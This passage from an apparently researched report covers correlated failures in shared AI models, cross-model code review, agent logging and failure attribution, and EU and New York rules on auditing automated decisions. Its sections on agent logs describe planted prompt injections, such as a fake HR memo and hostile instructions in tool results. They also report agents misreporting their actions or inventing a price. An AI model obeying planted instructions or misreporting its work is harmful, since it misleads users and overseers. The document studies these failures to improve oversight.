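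Results for particular pairs also depend on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that most of its models deviated in strongly correlated ways across 62 tasks, but that Claude and Gemini were nearly independent, with a correlation of 0.12. In Kohli's panel, a Claude and a Gemini model were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. A company that wants an independent reviewer therefore has to measure independence on its own tasks.

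Programming gives the clearest evidence that ability matters as well as difference. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and rewrite their own and each other's programs without running them.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

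When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it also fixed three but broke 13. Yet GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so a model reviewing its own work doesn't always repeat its errors.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining two models. The study is small and has a single author.

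A reviewer's effort level is another shared setting. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 wrong patches that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests but failed a stricter one. It accepted 45% of them at high effort and 67% at low effort. Medium effort was within two percentage points of high, so a switch from high to medium, like the one Anthropic made in March, would have made little difference to this reviewer. A switch to low could have weakened every reviewer on the default setting at once. These rates are somewhat uncertain, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

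Claude now writes roughly 90% of the Claude Code team's code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) explains that the team tries to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverted changes. Those are sensible outcomes to measure, but a fault shows up in them only after someone notices it, and the caching fault was live for 15 days.

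After that fault, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer again on the changes that had introduced it. With access to the other code repositories it needed for context, the reviewer found the fault when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. Both are Claude models, but Opus 4.7 is more capable. The fault arose where Claude Code, the programming interface and the model's thinking feature meet, so a reviewer that could read only one repository might not have had the evidence to find it. This was one known bug, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raised. Still, giving reviewers access to more repositories is a better-supported remedy than adding a second reviewer with the same limited view.

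### One part to test and repair

The case for shared components is that one team can test a part far more thoroughly than thousands of separate teams could, and a single repair reaches everyone. Cloudflare restored most of its traffic by distributing one old file, within six minutes of stopping the bad ones. If every website ran its own bot filter, each would have to find its own faults, and many would be closed for more than three hours a year. If each site's own filter failed for ten hours a year (another invented figure), sharing one that failed for three would cut every site's lost time by 70%. A shop with no close competitor would be foolish to refuse the shared filter just because other shops would be closed at the same time.

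Kim and colleagues also found advantages in their simulated job market when employers shared one model. Applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose. People with time to apply everywhere also had less of an advantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked people at random. But employers were less likely to hire the best applicants than when they used a variety of models.

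This argument is strong for a part that seldom changes, but both of these parts changed often. Cloudflare rebuilt its feature file every five minutes, and Anthropic made three changes that caused problems in about six weeks. As with Waymo's software releases, the checks have to run again on every new version, including versions of files that people don't usually think of as software.

Releasing changes gradually is the best compromise, because it limits a failure to some machines or users. If Cloudflare had first sent each feature file to 1% of its machines and waited five minutes, most customers would probably never have received the bad one. The delay would have left them exposed to each new kind of bot for five more minutes. But a gradual release can make a fault harder to diagnose. Cloudflare's engineers were updating the database gradually, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered,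 which led them to suspect an attack. Engineers need to record which version each machine or user has and compare the groups, or they will see only a confusing mixture of good and bad results.

Customers can also prepare their own alternatives, but improvised ones bring risks. After the outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies that had worked around Cloudflare, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary accounts and connections were still open.

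As a simpler check, a company that relies on a shared AI agent can take a few dozen of its own tasks with known answers, including one that resumes after a long break, and run them every day. A set this small would miss a 3% drop in performance, but it could reveal an agent that keeps forgetting what it is doing. It would also give the company evidence independent of the vendor's tests.

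## Agent logs: experiments on finding where a failure began

A company that tests its agent every day can learn that the agent has got worse, but it still has to find out why. Experiments in 2026 partly support using the log of the whole run to find the cause, since the final action often shows no sign of an upstream fault. A log helps a great deal when it records how information passed from one step to the next, which most logs don't. Even with a full record, automated methods often misidentify where a failure began, and people often accept a wrong answer because the steps that led to it look reasonable.

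### Faults that the finished work doesn't show

*AgentS4D* builds its test cases from 76 office tasks, such as merging four policy files into a staff manual. The researchers created 328 cases by planting hostile text in the material the agent would use, then ran each case on 20 combinations of harness and model. They decided what would count as unsafe in each case before starting the 6,560 runs.

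After an unsafe run, a program sorts the evidence into seven checkpoints: taking in content, judging its source and authority, planning, running a tool, contacting an outside service, changing stored state, and delivering the result. One run can leave evidence at several checkpoints. A checkpoint shows where evidence appeared, which may not be where the fault began.

Agents did something unsafe in 4,461 runs, or 68%. In 818 of those, someone who checked only the delivered result would have found no evidence of it, and in 810 of the 818 the agent still completed the task.

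In one case involving the staff manual, for example, a memo planted under the false authority of the human resources department includes a table of invented personal data. A reader can find the data if the agent copies it into the manual, but if the agent emails it to somebody instead, the manual may have nothing wrong with it.

These figures are a good reason to look beyond the finished work, but weak evidence against reviewing actions. Of the 810 completed runs, 649 left evidence when the agent ran a tool, contacted an outside service or changed stored state, and a reviewer of individual actions could in principle have found it. The other 161 left evidence only at the earlier checkpoints. The delivered result also held some evidence in 82% of all unsafe runs, though a busy reader might not have noticed it. The shares are rough because nobody has compared the program's sorting with human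 judgement.

### Logging tool calls and logging transfers

Many agent logs mainly record the agent's tool calls and their results. Shah and Kathrotia argue that this misses the moments when faults enter, which is when the harness moves information from one place to another. They count eight such transfers: reading a tool's result, assembling the prompt, compacting the history, writing a memory, merging memories, acting, rolling back to an earlier state, and handing work to another agent.

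The harness writes a short record at each transfer. The record lists what went in and what came out, where it came from, how far the agent may trust it, and which approval covers it. Each record also contains a fingerprint of the one before, so altering or deleting a record leaves a visible break. The agent cannot write to this log.

They tested the design on 240 runs of several steps. Half were sound, and the other half contained one of six faults, with 20 runs for each:

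- A tool's result contains hostile instructions and a false account of its own source.
- Compaction drops one of the user's rules.
- The harness merges memories and loses the limits on how the agent may use a statement.
- The agent uses a single approval again after the harness has rolled the session back.
- The harness rolls back the files and the conversation, but the server running the model keeps its processed copy of the abandoned text.
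- A helper agent exceeds the permissions it received, or passes on untrusted material.

The fault on the server is especially hard to find. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which leftovers from abandoned text changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The text was no longer in the prompt, so even a perfect log of every prompt would not have shown the leftovers.

| What the log contains | Faulty runs caught | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs with the origin correctly located |
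|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard events in the agent's run | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Every transfer, exact comparisons only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Every transfer, plus checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Tool calls alone exposed 20 of the 120 faults. The standard event log flagged a larger share of the sound runs than of the faulty ones, so the number of faults it flagged overstates how well it did. The full records exposed 118 faults. Exact comparisons, which need no language model, found 110 of these and missed only cases in which compaction had lost a rule by paraphrasing it.

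The fault in merged memories shows why the logs differ so much. In an invented version of the house seller's inbox example, a stranger's email says the solicitor has a new address. The agent reads it on Monday and later stores the address as a fact. On Friday, in a new session, the user asks the agent to send the solicitor the signed contract.

| What happens | Log of tool calls | Record of transfers |
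|---|---|---|
| On Monday the agent reads the email | Read message 52 | Text 52 came from an outside sender and has low trust |
| The harness merges memories overnight | Nothing | Memory 9 came from text 52, and the user has not confirmed it |
| On Friday the harness assembles the prompt | Nothing | Memory 9 enters the prompt |
| The agent sends the contract | Send contract to new address | The address came from memory 9 |

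In the log of tool calls, a reviewer sees two ordinary entries four days apart and nothing that connects them. A program can use the record of transfers to follow the identifiers from the contract back to the stranger's email. It can do this before the contract goes out, because the harness runs its checks before applying each change. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the links between each piece of text and its source, the share of origins located fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

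Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that they had designed their records to capture. A log that doesn't record memory merges could hardly have caught a fault in one. They also built the fault-free runs, and zero false alarms in 120 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. They acknowledge that the design still needs testing on live systems. The experiment shows that some faults leave no trace in ordinary logs and that a few extra fields can expose them, but it doesn't show that such records would catch 98% of faults in daily use.

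Those fields are often missing in practice. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers replayed existing agent runs through a program that checked them against general safety rules. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. The program caught most attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs because the logs didn't show whether anyone had approved the agent's actions.

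### Locating the first wrong step

Failure attribution is the task of working out which step caused a run to fail. A widely used test, Who&When, contains logs of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Annotators marked the decisive step in each, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In one of these runs, an agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compares two rankings and overlooks *Demon Slayer*, so the number of shared films reported at step 19 is five instead of six. The decisive step is 16, because the table is correct and step 19 only repeats the count it received.

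Early results were very poor. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of the first three methods found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases. They add that models able to read very long texts also did badly at locating errors in TRAIL, a set of hand-annotated agent logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that those first methods found 16% to 18% of the decisive steps in the shorter Who&When logs, less than the 19% expected from picking a step at random.

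Methods have improved a lot since. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, report finding 52.7% of the decisive steps across all 184 runs. Their program first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then looks for events that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where each came from and what it affected, and asks a model to choose the decisive one. The same model, GLM-5.2, found only 17.9% when it read the same log all at once, so the difference came from how the two methods used the log.

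The gap is much smaller if an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct, with the simple method scoring 68.5% and DeFA 71.7%. An engineer who is going to read the surrounding steps anyway therefore gains little from DeFA, but a program that has to rewind the run to just before the error needs the exact step.

Checking more of the record can be a waste. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) has a model check whether agents correctly used the information they received. On three sets of runs, checking only the most relevant 13% to 23% of exchanges did at least as well as checking all of them. A longer list of suspicious exchanges includes more that are unrelated to the failure.

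A more capable model is not an obvious remedy either. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models and found no clear relation between general ability and success at finding the decisive step. On average, the models found that step in 44% of the shorter Who&When logs and 27% of the longer ones. Jiang and colleagues also collected 50 runs by telecoms agents in which users had complained about a specific mistake. Their method, which works backwards from the complaint, named at least one true cause in 47% of them.

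### What a complete record adds

The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. This is a serious omission in a test of upstream faults, because readers can't tell whether an agent reasoned badly or was given bad input. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge that developers using these logs could not reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of the 184 cases.

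To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues recorded 220 new failures in full, including each agent's instructions and input, and had a model investigate them. The model found the decisive step in 17% of cases when given only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when given the complete record. Its accuracy at naming the responsible agent rose from 54% to 66%. When the model could also rerun the system from a suspected step to see whether a change there mattered, it found the decisive step in 33% of cases.

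The complete record made a large difference, but the model still misplaced about two failures in three, even with the correct answer to each task. Without those answers, it located 26% of the steps.

Some of the remaining difficulty is in the question itself, because even experts don't always agree on where a failure began. When experts independently labelled these failures, their agreement was 0.64 on the decisive step and 0.72 on the responsible agent, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion, so an automated method that disagrees with the final label may sometimes give a defensible answer.

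The number of upstream faults counted in the same logs also depends on the definition of where a failure begins. Suppose an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent lets it through. The failure begins with the invention under the Who&When definition, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. Recording both steps is usually sensible for repairing a system, because the checker may not be able to detect the next invented fact.

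*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claiming that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. Researchers should restore the agent to a saved state, change only that part of the history, and let the same agent continue. Two language models classified 41 papers on failure analysis; one found only one paper that did anything close to this, and the other found three. The inbox experiment in which a scripted user restated the forgotten rule after compaction meets much of the standard. For most other causes named in this field, a person or model read a finished log and judged what would have happened.

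That criticism is fair for causal claims, but it matters less when attribution is used for repair, where a wrong guess wastes only some effort. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that rewrites an agent's written instructions. The agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the same system ran without the diagnoses.

### Planted errors and natural ones

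High scores in this field usually come from planted errors. Who&When Pro, a newer and much larger collection, starts from successful runs. Its makers insert an error into each run and keep only the runs that then fail (*ReCast*, 2026). The point where each failure began is therefore known without experts having to agree on it, but it may also be too easy to find. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the collection's single-agent runs because methods already locate nearly all of their errors.

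In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on words and fragments of words. It located 90.9% of the planted errors in Who&When Pro but only 27.1% of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected. Methods that needed no training also showed a gap between planted errors and natural failures.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
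| Word-based classifier (Duan and colleagues) | 90.9% | 27.1% |
| Dependency map, GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | 80.3% | 52.7% |
| Whole log at once, GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | 69.7% | 17.9% |

The classifier was trained on thousands of planted errors but only about 200 natural failures, which probably explains part of its drop. The model that read the whole log at once wasn't trained on either set, but it still found planted errors about four times as often as natural ones. The natural failures in the table come from two collections, so only the bottom two rows are directly comparable.

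An inserted error may stand out because it doesn't fit the surrounding steps, but it can also leave more mechanical clues. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs of one type, the step with the inserted error was the only one whose text differed from the copy in the coordinating agent's notes. They removed those notes before testing. A method with access to them could have scored well by finding the mismatch, without analyzing the failure.

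The same caution applies to Shah and Kathrotia's 98.3%, which was measured entirely on planted faults. Exact comparisons, which don't depend on how a step is worded, reached 91.7% on their own, so odd wording can explain little of the result. But natural faults may not fall into the six known types that were planted. Like source labels, these records would not show that an entry in a trusted database was out of date.

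### People who read the record

Automated attribution starts from a run already known to have failed, but a person using an agent first has to notice the failure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people do this, each with 12 participants. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

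In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year would save with annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, which affected six participants, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three got to the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza with side dishes, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket, when the basket held only two. The browser showed the real basket, but the participant believed the log.

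Participants found the log long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. The second study therefore tested three kinds of summary. Participants judged whether the answer to each finished task was correct, with the full log still available.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
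| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart, which focused on process, was the least effective at exposing wrong answers. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". An upstream fault can easily produce this reaction, because each step that follows from a false premise can be sound.

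The list did better, perhaps because it included things that a record of actions leaves out, such as a price the agent never found or an assumption that the family wanted no guests. But each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. But a display that makes people more confident in their mistakes is a poor safeguard for irreversible actions, even if it saves time on routine work.

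All participants in the first two studies worked for a large technology company and were somewhat familiar with agents, so the general public would probably not do better. The second study used runs by GPT-4o, an old model. Newer agents presumably make fewer crude errors, which may leave reviewers with the subtle ones.

### Storage, privacy and attention

Storage is the smallest of the burdens. Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes each, so a run with 1,000 transfers produces about half a megabyte, and writing a record usually takes around 15 millionths of a second. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte, a real expense but one that a company of that size can plan for. Agents that work by looking at a screen need far more space. A screenshot can't be retaken once the page has changed, so the originals have to be kept, and for 1,000 transfers they take up hundreds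 of megabytes or more.

Privacy is harder to deal with. A complete record of the house seller's agent would contain a second copy of every message the agent opened, including the buyer's offer and the solicitor's letters, and the user may not know that this copy exists. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping only coded fingerprints in the main log and putting the full text in a store with restricted access. A fingerprint can prove that a text hasn't changed, but a reviewer has to read a summary to find out whether it lost a rule. Shah and Kathrotia also point out that if part of a conversation feeds a long-term memory, the harness must keep that part for as long as the memory lasts. The agent's log could therefore still hold an old message after the user deletes it.

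A short retention period would limit the exposure but could destroy the evidence before anyone discovers the fault. A sensible compromise is to keep the full text for a month or two, keep the identifiers for longer, and, when a user asks, delete a memory together with the text it came from. Some faults discovered late would then be impossible to explain, which seems acceptable for newsletters but less acceptable for medical or financial decisions.

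Attention is the main limit on how many logs a person can check. At 8.7 minutes a task, including the time participants spent thinking aloud and writing down their reasons, a person would need more than seven hours to check 50 of an agent's tasks. Automated analysis is far cheaper. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method analysed 1,228 failed runs for about $1.90 in total. Its answers are often wrong, so an engineer should treat the step it identifies as a place to start reading.

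For an ordinary user, the best time to catch a bad assumption may be before it enters the log. Participants in the first study liked it when the agent asked them to clarify something, and some wanted it to ask all its questions at once. The agent made up the youth price for six people, and three of them never noticed. A question about the price would have taken a few seconds to answer or look up.

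## Audit scope: what European and New York rules count as the decision

A company can keep a complete record of how its system reached a result and still have no duty to show it to anyone. Whether it has that duty depends on audit scope, meaning the parts of a system that a law, standard or contract requires an auditor to examine. Laws on automated decisions usually apply their duties to "the decision", so what they cover depends largely on where the decision starts. For example, a bank may refuse a loan because of a score that another company calculated, and a recruiter may reject an applicant after reading only a program's summary of the application. EU law and New York City law differ on where the decision starts.

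### The credit score in the SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies lenders with a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave alike. A lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

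OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, lost, and appealed to a German court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The dispute was over whether a score could be such a decision, or only the bank's refusal.

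In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would owe no explanation of the score because it had decided nothing. The bank might owe one but generally couldn't give it, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The judges warned that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" would create a risk of circumvention and, with three parties involved, could leave a gap in protection.

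Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A law that authorises it must require the scorer to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data, so the safeguards cover the stored records as well as the score.

The ruling depends on a factual finding by the German court, which had reported that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the CJEU relied on this description. SCHUFA can't tell from a score alone whether it counts as a decision, because the same score could be a decision at a bank that follows it automatically and only a piece of information at a bank that weighs it against payslips and savings.

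Reliance on a score is also hard to measure. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The bank may rely heavily on the scores, or it might have refused most of these applicants anyway because of their payslips. A better test would be to give staff the same files with different scores and count how many decisions change.

### What the scorer has to explain

In a later case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and a second court asked the CJEU what the firm now had to do.

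In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as the German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen quotes the judgment. The firm does not have to hand over the algorithm. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that the matter can go to closed proceedings if trade secrets are at issue. The court also suggested telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

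That last kind of explanation is well suited to finding upstream faults. If CK learned that one unpaid bill had made the difference, she would know which record to check. She would also know whether she had paid the bill, while the phone company and the scoring firm might not. The person affected can therefore be an independent check. But this check comes only after the refusal and only if she asks for an explanation, and many people would try another phone company instead.

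### Four ways out of the high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by their intended purpose before anyone uses them. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruiting staff and judging creditworthiness. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements cover work done well before the final action, but for most systems on the list the provider, usually the developer, checks compliance itself and needs no outside auditor.

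Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a listed system if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that qualify for the exemption and systems that do not.

| Condition | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
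| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed text | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official references to the relevant law | Recommending an outcome in the case |

According to the draft, authorities should read the conditions narrowly and in light of the general principle that an exempt system does not "materially influence" the outcome. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting which of them will be good employees is.

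The draft also prevents a provider from avoiding the high-risk rules just by adding a person who approves the result, or by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. The European Commission would judge the parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, and it explicitly applies this to agents that work through linked actions. A procedural part keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to such an output.

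The exemption for "preparatory" tasks does not undo the SCHUFA ruling, at least for credit scores. The judges in that case refused to treat a score as preparatory, and the exemption is never available for scoring people because that is profiling. The harder cases are tools that pass on information about a person without openly evaluating them.

### A tool that summarises job applications

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications and buys a tool to narrow them down. Small differences in what the tool does would change its classification. The results below show how the draft would classify hypothetical versions of the tool. The second result is a judgement call.

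| What the tool does | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies degrees, employers and dates into fixed fields | Exempt | It changes the format without evaluating anyone |
| Writes a summary that recruiters read instead of the application | Probably high-risk | It decides what the recruiter learns about each applicant |
| Describes how well each applicant fits the job | High-risk | It assesses suitability |
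| Predicts who is likely to stay in the job | Always high-risk | It profiles applicants |
| Corrects the language in a recruiter's finished notes | Exempt | It improves completed human work |
| Checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies, using anonymous data | Exempt | It doesn't affect current applicants |
| Copies fields into a program that ranks applicants | High-risk as a whole | The parts jointly influence the shortlist |

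A plain summary contains no score, and its maker could call it a preparatory task that adds structure to what a recruiter reads. But every summary leaves something out, and in a comparable example about visa files, the European Commission exempts a sorting program only if it doesn't filter out or hide documents. A summary that omits an applicant's nursing licence hides the most important line in the file, and a recruiter who rejects that applicant will see nothing wrong. The case for an exemption is much stronger if recruiters read every application in full and use the summary only as an index.

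Even the simplest version can determine an outcome by mistake. The draft exempts a tool that organises information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search, on the ground that it has no material impact on selection. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, an error the final version may correct.) If the tool fails to record an applicant's nursing licence, a search for licensed nurses will not return her, and she will be excluded without anyone rejecting her or knowing that she applied.

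The exemption thus depends on what a tool is meant to do and doesn't account for upstream faults, which arise when the tool fails. This is sensible because any filing system can lose a document, and treating every such tool as high-risk would cover most office software. A human clerk who misfiles an application also does the same harm. An exempt tool remains subject to the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate whether or not there is an automated decision, though this helps an applicant only if somebody discovers the error.

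### Who classifies the tool, and from when

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for an exemption. It must write down the system's purpose, why the system is on the high-risk list, which condition exempts it, and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database before selling it or putting it into use. Authorities can ask for the written assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

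The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since reduced the public record by deleting two items from the registration form. In the original form, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of these items was a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. The provider still has to name the condition it relies on, so an outsider can learn that the provider considers a summarising tool "preparatory", but not why. The stated aim was to cut costs, but dropping one paragraph seems to save very little for a provider that has to write the full assessment anyway, and it removes the part that outsiders could most easily have challenged.

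The same amendment postponed most of the high-risk rules for systems on the list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, a European employer using a hiring tool has to comply with the GDPR but not yet with the Act's high-risk requirements. The amendment did not postpone the section containing the duty to register exempt systems, as the European Commission's *Article 49* page shows, but it did postpone the section containing the exemption. It is unclear what a registration would mean before the exemption applies.

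Many tools will stay exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling that type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A maker of recruitment software therefore has an incentive to launch before December 2027 and call later changes minor.

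The technical standards that would help providers comply are also late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its author keeps up to date. The draft guidelines are not binding, and some of the classifications above could change in the final version. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that consultation on the draft would close on 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

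### New York's test of weight

New York City has enforced an audit requirement for automated employment decision tools since July 2023. Local Law 144 defines these as programs based on machine learning, statistics or similar techniques that issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. It excludes tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and databases when they aren't used in this way.

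The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed it further. Under its rules, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent audit from within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

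This definition would probably leave out the tool that writes summaries, because a paragraph of prose is hardly a simplified output, even if it is all the recruiter reads.

The test of weight is also easy to satisfy without reducing the tool's influence. Suppose an employer marks every candidate out of ten in two ways and combines them:

final mark = 0.3 × tool's score + 0.7 × interview mark

The interview has more than twice the weight, so the tool seems to fall outside the law. But suppose that interviewers give nearly everyone a seven or an eight, while the tool uses the whole scale. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.5 for the interview marks and 3 for the tool's scores, their contributions to the spread of the final mark are 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If the two sets of marks are unrelated, the tool accounts for

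0.9² / (0.9² + 0.35²) ≈ 87%

of the variance in the final marks. The tool decides most of the ranking although the employer can truthfully say that the interview counts for more. Under the European draft, which covers any evaluation that "appreciably influences" the process, this tool would be high-risk.

### An audit that misses the unequal stage

The required audit computes an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

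impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

For a tool that gives scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. They calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They don't have to test whether the tool's judgements are correct, and the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

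The ratio describes only the stage at which the tool works. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a large company. A program extracts the dates from each CV, and a fixed rule written by the personnel department removes anyone with an employment gap of more than a year. More women than men have taken time off to care for children, so the rule removes more women. A machine-learning tool then ranks the remaining applicants and picks some for interview.

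| Stage | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Pass the rule on gaps | 600 (60%) | 300 (30%) | 0.5 |
| Chosen by the ranking tool | 120 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Whole process | 12% | 6% | 0.5 |

The auditor examines the ranking tool and correctly reports a ratio of 1.0. Yet a woman who applies is half as likely as a man to get an interview. The ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios at each stage, 0.5 × 1.0, so the ranking tool leaves the inequality from the earlier stage unchanged. The employer may well conclude that the earlier stage needs no audit, because a person wrote the rule and the program only copies dates.

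A ranking tool that made up for the earlier loss would look worse in the audit. To send 120 women to interviews, it would have to choose 40% of the remaining women and 20% of the remaining men. The audit would then show a ratio of 0.5 for men, even though male and female applicants would have had the same chance of an interview.

Auditing only the end of the process has the opposite weakness. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the US Supreme Court considered a written promotion test. About 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed it. The employer then promoted about 23% of the black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that this result answered the complaint. The Court disagreed, because a good overall result for the group did not help the people whom the test had excluded. An auditor therefore needs figures for every stage as well as for the whole process.

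### What a missing audit means

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting these numbers. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The employer knows the facts that would settle this, such as how much weight it gives the tool, but doesn't have to publish them.

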